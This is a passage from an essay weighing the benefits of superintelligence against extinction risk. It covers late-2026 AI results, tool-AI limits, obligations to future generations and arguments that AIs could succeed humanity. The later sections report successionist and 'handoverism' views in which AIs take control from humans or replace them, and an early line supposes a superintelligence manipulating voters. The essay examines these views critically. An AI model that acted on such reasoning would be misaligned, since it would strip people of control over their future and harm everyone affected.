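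Solving climate change depends even less on new ideas. Engineers already know how to build solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors, but countries disagree about who should pay, and each wants the others to cut emissions first. Amodei expects AI to make clean technology so cheap that many objections disappear. That is plausible and would help a great deal, though somebody would still have to build it all. A superintelligence might overcome political resistance by manipulating voters or taking charge, but few people who want it to fix the climate want it to do that.

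The hidden premise is therefore fairly plausible for ageing and some diseases, but much weaker for poverty and climate change. This matters because the strongest case for taking the risk now depends on ageing, which most people don't have in mind when they talk about solving the world's problems.

### What AI had achieved by late 2026

Amodei's forecast has not come true yet, but it applies only once powerful AI arrives. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July 2026 he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year. He blamed the limits of current AI, of researchers' ability to use it, and of the infrastructure around them. In September he repeated the forecast, and *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude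 had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes.

By November, Amodei was using the forecast to promote Anthropic's share offering. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), he said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness might no longer be major unsolved problems in less than ten years. His essay had made such timelines conditional on powerful AI existing first.

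OpenAI reported a more measurable result that month. A drug often works by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and designing a new protein to do this means finding a shape that fits. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 designed such shapes by reasoning and writing code. A laboratory tested 322 of these small proteins against five targets, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, attached, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of the successes were for one target, and only one was for the hardest. When the researchers asked for new versions of the parts that six small antibodies use to grip their target, 128 of 182 designs attached.

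One specialised AI model still supplied the proteins' chemical sequences, and others helped choose which designs to test. OpenAI acknowledges that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, originally reported higher success rates, although the two studies may have filtered designs and defined success differently. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* notes that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory still needs years of testing before it could become a medicine.

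AI has made more dramatic progress in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and then names the disease. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives these results:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference works |
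|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83.2% correct | 36.1% correct |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% correct | 46.8% correct |

The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the physicians were generalists working alone, while hospitals would usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. Most of the system's skill came from the underlying language model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short instruction, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

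Microsoft did not measure whether any patient got better. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the test took place entirely in writing, and that another program could make up the answer to a question if the file lacked it. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected 13 of the official diagnoses. Trials with real patients have begun elsewhere. Inc. Russia reports that Google tested its own diagnostic system in urgent-care visits while doctors watched, and published the study in *The Lancet* the same month.

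Even so, a gap of more than 30 percentage points is large enough to allow for considerable error, and doctors can use systems like these without waiting for superintelligence. How many lives the systems save will depend largely on whether hospitals adopt them and whether clinics can afford to treat the diseases they diagnose.

### Tools instead of a superintelligence

Aguirre thinks tool AI could give people almost everything they want from AI. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, he sorts systems by how many of three worrying properties they have, which are autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions, for example, is autonomous but narrow and not very clever. He would allow systems that combine two of the properties, but with much more care. For bigger jobs, engineers could connect several limited systems so that people can monitor the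 combined system. When a system acts alone, its makers would have to state and justify the probability that it will break its limits, as engineers do in other fields where failures can kill people.

To keep companies from crossing the line, Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also make developers pay for any harm done by a system that combines all three properties, even if they were careful. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from that rule.

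Aguirre admits that cures will take longer this way, and that this is a real drawback. But he argues that humanity can wait until superintelligence is safe, and that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. The claim about almost everyone is roughly true if the wait is short. At today's death rate, about 620 million people, or one in thirteen of those now alive, would die during a ten-year wait. About 2.5 billion would die during a forty-year wait at the same rate, and the rate will rise as the people now alive grow older.

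His proposal also underlies an objection to Bostrom's slogan that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. Critics call the slogan a false dichotomy because it leaves out a world in which people use limited AI, better institutions and perhaps human enhancement to become healthier and wiser, which would also make them less likely to take a foolish gamble. The objection is fair to the slogan and to Bostrom's basic model, in which medicine never improves unless someone launches a superintelligence. But Bostrom also says that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, so the objection is less fair to the paper as a whole.

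One reply is that tools would be too slow. Amodei insists that he means an artificial biologist that chooses experiments, directs laboratories and invents methods, not a tool for analysing data. He expects the speed-up to come from handing over the whole process. Aguirre answers that the world already has millions of talented people whose work AI could speed up. Nobody knows how much slower progress would be with tools alone. If, for example, tools doubled the pace of biology and Amodei's AI multiplied it by ten, 50 years of progress would take 25 years with tools and five with his AI.

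Waiting twenty extra years would be terrible for many patients, but it might be justified if the risk fell far enough in the meantime. Amodei himself accepts some delay. In September 2026 he said that slowing down by even a year or two and using the time for alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

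A reply that is harder to answer is that specialised tools tend to give way to general systems that work autonomously. OpenAI says that specialised biology models take expertise to operate and often need retraining for a new task, whereas a scientist can redirect GPT-6.2 by typing a new instruction. Customers will usually prefer the general system, and they will often want it to finish the job alone. The late-2026 results show that AI can be very useful before it becomes superintelligent, but they are weaker evidence for Aguirre because the most impressive came from general models, which are already some way towards what he wants to prevent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discussed the dangers of powerful AI using the same definition he had used when discussing its benefits.

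GPT-4b micro is a better example of a narrow tool. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes how the company trained this small model on protein data and used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, a possible route to treating ageing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* reports that two of the proteins worked up to 50 times better than the existing versions in early tests. Rejuvenating cells in a dish is far from rejuvenating people, but this was useful work on the hardest of the four problems, done with a model that can do little else.

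Tools can also spread dangerous abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing the OpenAI model without the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before on three of its four tests of biological knowledge. Designing a vaccine requires much of the same knowledge as designing a plague. Aguirre acknowledges this danger and would restrict what developers can release to the public, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they can download and modify.

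These abilities could make a long wait more dangerous. McAleese (2022) argued in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to solve alignment but leaves them exposed for longer to other threats, such as engineered diseases, that a superintelligence might prevent. Delay then tends to lower the total risk if AI is the larger danger and raise it if the other threats are larger. Anyone who wants to rely on tools for fifty years therefore needs a plan for keeping the most dangerous ones away from people who would misuse them during that time.

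### What the money could buy

People who want to build superintelligence to help the sick and the poor could also help them more directly. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, has estimated in recent years that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, mostly by protecting young children from malaria and other diseases. Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that investment in AI came to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If it is $300 billion, which is probably too low for 2026, one percent would be $3 billion. At $5,000 a life, that would save 600,000 people, about as many as malaria kills in a year.

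The calculation can't be extended to the whole sum. At the same price per life, $300 billion would save 60 million people a year, which is nearly as many as die from all causes, including old age, which bed nets can't prevent. Even the first $3 billion would probably save fewer people than simple division gives, because charities would use up the cheapest opportunities and each further life would cost more to save.

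A bigger problem is that most of this money would never have gone to charity. Investors pay for data centres because they expect a profit. If governments banned superintelligence, investors would put most of the money into other investments, and very little would reach children at risk of malaria. So it would be wrong to blame those children's deaths on AI companies' spending.

The comparison fits governments and donors better, since they can choose between an AI project and a vaccination campaign. It also tests how seriously people take the original argument, because anyone who thinks disease and poverty are urgent enough to justify a risk of extinction should be even more eager to save lives for $5,000 each without that risk. Some of them do support such work. Amodei, for example, mentions in his essay that he was an early donor to GiveWell.

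### Whether the subject is a distraction

Some people complain that both hope for superintelligence and fear of it take attention away from problems that already exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out an argument for the hopeful kind of distraction, as an objection to preparing for a wide range of challenges. The argument is that if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, work on other problems will have been wasted, and if it is aligned, it will solve them for us, so we should work on alignment and leave the rest until later. Whatever its merits for problems that have not arisen yet, this reasoning fails for malaria, because the people who will die of it next year cannot wait for a superintelligence.

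An essay in the magazine Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, argues that talk of extinction could distract from sober discussion of how to regulate AI. It also argues that holding AI back could deprive us of tools against pandemics and climate change. This second point is an objection to stopping all AI, but a much weaker one to Aguirre's plan, which would still allow AI that designs vaccines.

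The usual reply is that people can worry about both AI catastrophe and present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI causing a catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more.

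Some measures would also help with both. Aguirre, for example, combines his limits on superintelligence with proposals against AI scams, fake images and manipulative feeds, and with income support for people who lose their jobs to automation. But politicians have limited time and foundations have limited money, and the experiments did not measure how they use them. If a legislature devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction, it will not hold one on scams that year.

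## Why future generations matter to the choice

Bostrom's 2026 models include only people who are alive now. Häggström objects that he cares about future generations too.

How much weight future generations should get depends on why we should want descendants. Some people think that more good lives make a better world, whoever lives them. Others want particular things to continue after they die, such as a family, a language or the search for a cure for cancer. These reasons can support different decisions about superintelligence.

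### The good in future lives

Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the supercluster of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it contains about ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. If they lived for a century, each second of delay in settlement would mean that over ten trillion fewer people could ever live. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

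This looks like an argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion for anyone who wants to maximise the total good, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He doesn't show the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct if the future lasts a billion years and each year contains the same amount of good:

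1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

If humanity's future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of it. Starting that future ten million years later loses the same amount if it ends on the same date either way. But a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway, so the longest delay worth accepting for that extra chance is more than ten million years. If humanity has an even chance of surviving, it is twenty million years.

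By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which almost any useful safety research would do. Bostrom noted even then that people who care only about those already alive should put more weight on speed.

### The danger of waiting

This argument omits the risks of waiting, which leaves humanity exposed to the other threats that McAleese described. Those risks accumulate every year, whereas the risk of launching superintelligence comes only once, so never building it might be the more dangerous choice.

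Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that launching superintelligence has a 10% chance of doing so but otherwise removes those dangers for good. Without a launch, humanity's chance of surviving n years is 0.999ⁿ. After about 105 years this falls to 90%, the same as the chance of surviving a launch. After a thousand years, it is 37%. In the world H.F. imagined, where people stay as they are for ten thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 22,000.

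A yearly risk of 0.1%, or about 9.5% a century, is high but within the range some experts accept. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate appears in *High risk, low reward*, puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and attributes more than half of that to AI. Natural disasters can't account for much of the rest, because if they were that deadly, our species would almost certainly not have survived for 300,000 years. The figure therefore depends on how dangerous human inventions are, which we have little evidence about. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, the same gamble carries as much risk as more than a thousand years of waiting.

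The gamble also doesn't have to happen today. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date can be applied to humanity as a whole, although he does not use it that way. In this version, m₀ is the yearly chance of extinction instead of one person's chance of dying, and m₁ is zero. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to m₀/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With m₀ at 0.1% and r at 10%, that is about 1%, compared with 19% for the average person alive today. The table shows the best waiting times if the launch risk starts at 50%.

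| What could happen during the wait | Launch risk falls 10% a year | Launch risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The average person dies (2.5% a year) | 9.5 years | launch now |
| Humanity dies out (1% a year) | 17 years | launch now |
| Humanity dies out (0.1% a year) | 39 years | 170 years |
| Humanity dies out (0.01% a year) | 62 years | 390 years |

The gap between the first and third rows reflects a conflict between the interests of living people and those of their descendants. If background risk is 0.1% a year, launching after nine and a half years gives humanity about an 80% chance of surviving, and launching after 39 years gives it 95%. But in Bostrom's basic model, the longer wait lowers the average living person's remaining life expectancy from about 900 years to about 560.

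Background risk also shrinks the ten-million-year figure. If that risk is 0.1% a year, cutting the launch risk from 10% to 9% justifies only about 11 more years of waiting.

This comparison assumes that superintelligence would end the other dangers. If it left them as they were, a launch would only add to the risk. It could also create new dangers, for instance if rival governments each had a superintelligence and went to war. The comparison also assumes that people can't reduce the other dangers without superintelligence. Suppose better vaccines, treaties and institutions halved the yearly risk every fifty years. The total chance of extinction over all future time would then be about 7%, less than the single 10% gamble. Anyone who would rule out superintelligence for the sake of future generations needs a plan that could reduce the risk by roughly this much.

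### How long the future could be

*High risk, low reward* raises a more basic problem for Bostrom's billions of years. Suppose every century is equally good and carries the same risk r of extinction. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries on average, which is just under a thousand if r is 0.1% but only four if r is 20%. Oddly, the more dangerous someone expects the world to remain, the less future there is to save. People who removed this century's risk completely, but could not reduce later risks, would gain only one century's worth of good.

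*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to another of Bostrom's scenarios, in which Earth has a population of a billion people for a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, existential risk must stay below about two in a million per century.

Astronomical figures therefore make sense only if the danger is high now but will soon become extremely low, an idea known as the time of perils. *High risk, low reward* finds little support for this idea. In its model, ending all future risk would have infinite value, but the paper identifies no proposal that could do so. Many enthusiasts think superintelligence could. If they are right, the long future is a reason to build one eventually and to take great care first. If they are wrong and nothing else makes humanity safe, humanity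 is unlikely to survive for billions of years, so the possibility can't justify much sacrifice now.

The quality of the future matters as well as survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse at all later times. Without the government, the future is worth 99% of its full value on average. With it, the future is worth 95%, so the safer choice is worse. A superintelligence that ended every danger by watching everyone forever might do more harm than good for the same reason.

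*Beyond Existential Risk* also describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with advancing science and a restored natural world. It shares the common intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving this one up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction. Simply adding up happy lives leads to the opposite conclusion, because a large enough population would justify the gamble. But anyone who trusts the intuition and thinks humans could reach such a world by themselves has much less reason to risk anything for a bigger one.

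### Caring about people we will never meet

Few parents have a child to add to the total good in the universe, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for reasons to care about future generations that are closer to ordinary life. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures later published in *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. The asteroid would not shorten our lives, yet most of us would be horrified. Scheffler expects that many cancer researchers would lose heart, since a cure might be decades away and would then help people only briefly. Fewer people would want children. Even historians and novelists might wonder whether to carry on.

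Some of the horror is about our friends and families dying early. To remove that part, Scheffler borrows the setting of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for 25 years. Everybody can live out a full life, but there will be nobody after them. He thinks apathy and despair would still spread.

Scheffler then points out that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, yet world leaders don't treat this as an emergency. If universal infertility would be a catastrophe and our own deaths are not, then in some ways the arrival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival. He considers the reply that people would mainly fear growing old with nobody to look after them, but he doesn't believe that robot caregivers would let them face the end of humanity calmly.

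Scheffler claims that much of what we value depends on others living after us. Even if no one did, people would still want relief from severe pain, and they would probably still care about their friends. He also thinks we want future people to actually exist, and would not be satisfied with a drug that made us falsely believe in them. This matters for superintelligence because a failed launch might kill everyone before they had time to despair. If only the despair were bad, a sudden extinction would avoid it. If Scheffler is right, the researcher's work would still lose much of its point.

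These are concerns of people now alive, so even a person-affecting view can count them. They support caution without assuming astronomical numbers of future people. A cancer researcher wants there to be future patients to cure, and a Welsh poet may want future readers of Welsh, but neither needs people around ten trillion stars. They also have little reason to hurry, provided humanity is reasonably safe in the meantime.

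The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, warned that this way of thinking could turn human history into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. If a life can be worthwhile only when worthwhile lives follow it, the last generation's lives are not worthwhile, and neither are those of any generation before it. Since humanity will end one day, the premise implies that nobody has ever had a worthwhile life. Johnston concludes that the premise must be false, and that the joys of food, music, conversation and raising children need no future to justify them.

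He is right about those joys, but most of Scheffler's case for caution still holds. Cancer research loses most of its purpose if there will soon be no patients. It keeps that purpose if humanity's end is distant, because a cure that helps people for ten thousand years is well worth finding.

Johnston also doubts that we care more about future strangers than about the people we love. He thinks a fairer test would make us choose between them. In his example, everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can save them, but humanity will then die out after they have lived their natural lives. Johnston doesn't claim to know what people would do if the numbers on each side were comparable. Someone who wants an early launch to save a dying parent faces a similar choice, except that a failed launch would kill the parent too.

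Two of Scheffler's commentators, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, pointed out that these reasons may be partly selfish, since we need successors to keep our own lives meaningful. As Johnston notes, a few more generations might be enough for that. So the argument is a weak reason to care about the year 10,000, but still a strong reason to avoid a launch that could kill everyone within a decade.

Timmerman makes a different objection in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. In the paper's example, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition, and nobody will photograph it or discuss it afterwards. While she works, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same visitors will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so she seems to have no reason to think it less worthwhile. Timmerman argues that most people's projects mainly concern the living, and that people whose projects depend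 on the future could find others that mean as much. If so, the end of humanity might be sad without making most people's lives worse overall.

This is convincing for the sculptor, but less so for a couple who want grandchildren or someone who has spent forty years on a vaccine. Even if people could adapt to being the last generation, that would be a poor reason to risk making them the last.

### Whether anyone must create happy people

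Wanting successors is different from having a duty to produce them. Most people think a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by choosing not to. Most also think it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to have a short life of constant pain. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. The puzzle is why a child's misery counts against having it when its happiness does not seem to count in favour.

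One explanation is that a miserable child exists and can complain, while a happy child who is never conceived has lost nothing. In 1967 the philosopher Jan Narveson argued along similar lines that we have no obligation to keep humanity going.

On this view, nobody is harmed if the ten trillion people Bostrom says we lose for every second we delay settling space are never born. We therefore have no reason to settle space sooner or prevent extinction for their sake. But we still have a duty not to create miserable people, which counts against a superintelligence that might create or permit suffering on a vast scale.

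Suppose that 1% of the next eight billion people will have lives so bad that it would be better if they had never been born. If we apply the asymmetry strictly, those 80 million lives count against having another generation, and the 7.9 billion good ones don't count in its favor. Everyone should then stop having children, which few believers in the asymmetry accept. Some answer that good lives can make up for bad ones in the same population, even though they are never a reason to create it. That would allow people to keep having children, and a superintelligence to fill the galaxy with mostly happy people, without requiring either.

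Another difficulty is that a decision as large as launching a superintelligence changes who is born. As Bostrom noted in 2003, different policies soon produce different people because they change which sperm fertilise which eggs. Suppose a hasty launch leads to a bleak but bearable world in 2200, while a later one would have led to a wonderful one. The people in the bleak world can't complain that they would have been better off with the later launch, because then they would never have existed. If an act can wrong only people who have a complaint against it, the hasty launch did not wrong them.

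Most people would still think it a terrible mistake. That suggests we should give some weight to how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, even if we have no duty to create more of them. This view gives us no reason to fill the universe with people, but it does give us good reason not to rush a decision that could shape everyone's lives for centuries.

### What would be bad about extinction

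A superintelligence could cause human extinction in different ways. It might kill everyone violently, or so suddenly that nobody felt anything. It might also persuade everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, so that the last person died peacefully after about 120 years. Philosophers have three main views about such cases.

On the equivalence view, human extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. The absence of later generations is also bad on the further-loss view. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better, because people suffer or because they damage nature. Most of them still oppose killing anyone to bring about extinction.

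| View | Violent killing | Sudden, painless death | Free choice to have no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible | Terrible, if death harms those who die | Not bad |
| Further loss | Terrible, and the future is lost too | Terrible, and the future is lost too | A great loss |
| Pro-extinctionism | Terrible, though the empty world is better | Wrong, though the empty world is better | Good |

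The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for the further-loss view. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. The second war kills only 1% more of the population, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Others who hold this view point to unfinished science, or to works of art that nobody would see. Some add that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons.

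Almost everyone agrees, then, that it would be terrible for a superintelligence to kill us all, but they disagree about how much the living should give up to prevent it. Suppose a successful launch would end nearly all deaths, and waiting ten years would cut the risk of the launch killing everyone by one percentage point. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the wait. On the equivalence view, the lower risk would save about 82 million lives on average, far fewer than would be lost by waiting. The wait would have to cut the risk by about seven and a half points to save as many lives as it lost.

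The further-loss view can reverse that judgement. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. One percent of that is five trillion, about 8,000 times as many people as would die during the wait. But this assumes humanity would last close to that long, which would require extinction risk to average less than about one in 100,000 per century.

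## Whether AIs could count as our descendants

Those trillions of future lives are lost only if nobody takes our place. A superintelligence that killed or outlasted us might fill the galaxy with minds it created. If those minds counted as our descendants, the end of humanity would be more like one generation replacing another than like an asteroid strike, and much of the impersonal case for caution would disappear.

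### Who hopes for AI successors

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made the idea of AIs as our descendants famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He has called future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form", as quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, says that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The writer Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. In a post that Kulveit quotes, he says "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth.

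Sam Altman's view is harder to classify. In a 2017 blog post, he wrote that we will be the first species to design its own descendants. He was contrasting a future in which humans fade away with one in which they merge with machines, and he preferred the merger. He thought that even becoming close friends with a chatbot might count as merging. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the line about descendants and treats it as a wish for human extinction.

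These ideas reached the general press in May 2026. In The Guardian, Spinney's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their minds to computers instead. The story comes from one guest's paraphrase, so it shows that some people in the industry talk this way but not how many. Three days before Spinney's article, Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), in Vox, called for a new humanism to stop the "AI successionists" from winning.

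People can also want AIs in charge without wanting humans to disappear. *Against Against Handover*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the word "handoverism" for the view that aligned AIs in control might serve human interests better than human politicians do. AI companies are now arguing over this idea. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that top executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AIs. He adds that Jan Leike, who works on alignment there, disavowed handoverism. Handing over control would be a huge gamble on the AIs' loyalty, but people would be making it for the sake of humans, whereas successionists would accept a world without humans.

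Kulveit suggests that successionism might spread among people who build AI partly because it removes their discomfort about their work. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, yet they work every day to make it more powerful. This conflicts with the wish, which nearly everybody has, to think of themselves as good. Successionism lets them see themselves as parents of the next stage of life instead of a danger to humanity. It also makes becoming obsolete less sad, and calling loyalty to humans a prejudice links successionism to the fight against racism, which most people admire.

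Some successionists may well have come to their view this way, but that would not make it false. Kulveit thinks it is false, but says his essay is about why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. One reader objected that somebody could write much the same essay about the fear of AI, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. Saving the world from AI is at least as heroic a role as building it, and Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideas of people who predict doom.

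### Hanson's definition of a descendant

The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson thinks that AIs are literally our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he starts from the claim that evolution favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He defines our "genes" as whatever parts of us code for our own behaviour and our descendants'. For at least the last ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. Engineers are now giving AIs a good deal of our culture, including our humour, friendship, law and art, and those AIs will pass it on to the AIs they help build. He therefore calls fighting AIs out of fear a huge evolutionary mistake.

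Hanson widens the definition further in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. By his definition, if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are technically your descendants, as are computer viruses you write and novels by people who have read yours. He thinks we should care about some descendants more than others, and that the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

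Some of his readers replied that few biologists use the word this way, and that stretching its meaning gives nobody a reason to care about AIs as they care about their children. The second objection is more serious. Evolution explains why we love our children, but we don't love them in order to spread our genes. A man who fathered a thousand children through a sperm bank would be very successful by the standard of natural selection, yet hardly any men want to do this.

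Hanson's own test also counts against launching a superintelligence hastily, because one that killed our children would do the greatest possible harm to our other descendants. In 2023 he thought AIs were at least decades from replacing humans in most jobs and much further from being able to kill everyone. That forecast looks less reliable after the AI progress since then.

Hanson compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber and attack those who stayed. He says it makes no sense to take sides against space people before any exist. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. Parents are in much the same position with superintelligence, since no ordinary child could compete with one. Hanson could answer that AIs will carry on everybody's culture and so are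 everybody's descendants. That should reassure only people who care as much about an heir to their culture as about their own children.

### Which ties matter

People feel tied to their descendants for several reasons that normally occur together. A child usually has its parents' genes, grows up in their home, shares many of their values, is conscious, and exists because of them. In unusual cases, only some of these are true.

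| Tie | Adopted child | Computer copy of a human mind | Alien raised by a human family | AI trained on human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Human, but not the parents' | None, though genes shaped the original brain | Not human | None |
| Upbringing | Yes | Remembers the original's | Yes | Only through text and training |
| Shared values | Usually | Yes, at first | Perhaps | Uncertain |
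| Consciousness | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Unknown |
| Exists because of us | No, because of other people | Yes | No | Yes |

Adoption shows that parents don't have to share a child's genes or have brought the child into existence. They don't have to share the child's values either, because a son who despises everything his parents believe is still their son. Causing something to exist is far from enough to make it our descendant, since we made plastic waste and computer viruses, and nobody treats those as heirs.

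Suppose a couple find an alien baby and raise it. If it loves them, shares their jokes and grieves when they die, most people would call it their child. Now suppose the couple learn that it has never felt anything, and that it cried and laughed only because this got it fed. They would probably feel that they had lost a child, or had never had one. So consciousness and real attachment seem to matter more than genes or origins, though the couple might never have found out that the alien lacked them.

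A computer copy of your grandmother's mind would remember her wedding and want what she wanted. If the copy is conscious, it has a better claim to be one of us than any other artificial mind. But it might think a thousand times faster than she did and edit its own character, so it might not resemble her for long.

An AI trained on human writing can learn a lot about human values without holding them, just as a historian can understand the Vikings without sharing their values. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) expects that AIs trained largely on human data will have preferences fairly close to ours, though he accepts that an AI could pick up human concepts without human preferences. He may be right about the typical case, but engineers train these systems further after they have learned from human writing, and can't yet reliably check what preferences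 they end up with.

Even an AI with every one of these ties would not automatically be entitled to replace us, just as adopting a child doesn't entitle that child to evict its siblings. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues more modestly that creating artificial beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. Such beings could supply some of what Scheffler thinks we need from future people, depending on what a person cares about. For example, an AI might keep the Welsh poet's work alive if it can enjoy a poem, but it will never need the researcher's cure for cancer.

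### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that we should plan our own extinction. His argument needs five premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, including being conscious.
2. We will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and our other faults, so their lives will be much better than ours.
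3. The same land, energy and materials will support more good life in them than in humans.
4. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if different individuals then exist.
5. Humanity can die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should let the human race end and leave the Earth's resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he doesn't say that anyone has a duty to take part or that governments should stop people having children.

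Shiller assumes the premises about technology and argues for the moral one. Most people think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even though a cleaner policy would also change who is born. Shiller sees no good reason to think that we must avoid making the future worse but are free not to make it better. He adds that if we counted only harms, we would have to reject nearly every large policy, because nearly all do some damage in the far future.

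He also answers several objections. One is that struggle and failure make a life richer. He replies that designers can give artificial creatures some of both, and that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery. Another is that medicine could perfect humans, but he thinks this would probably be harder than starting afresh, and humans would still need farmland. A third is that the world would be poorer without humans. He replies that designed creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small communities of humans could remain.

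Shiller's premise about how much humans would lose looks the weakest. He considers whether the last humans would be lonely, but many people alive now would also lose something they care about a great deal if humanity were going to end. He regards their attachment as understandable but without a weighty justification. Yet people can suffer a loss even if they can't justify their attachment, just as losing a wedding ring is a loss to someone who can't explain why a replacement won't do.

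Shiller's offer to keep a few humans also leaves it unclear why the rest must be replaced. Bostrom estimates that about ten trillion stars are within reach. If artificial minds could live around all the others, leaving our solar system to humans would reduce their resources by only one part in ten trillion. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would still regret the loss, but future generations as a whole would live almost exactly as well, and Shiller's principle applies to sacrifices that *greatly* improve their lives. The case for replacement is much stronger if humans and AIs must share a single planet permanently.

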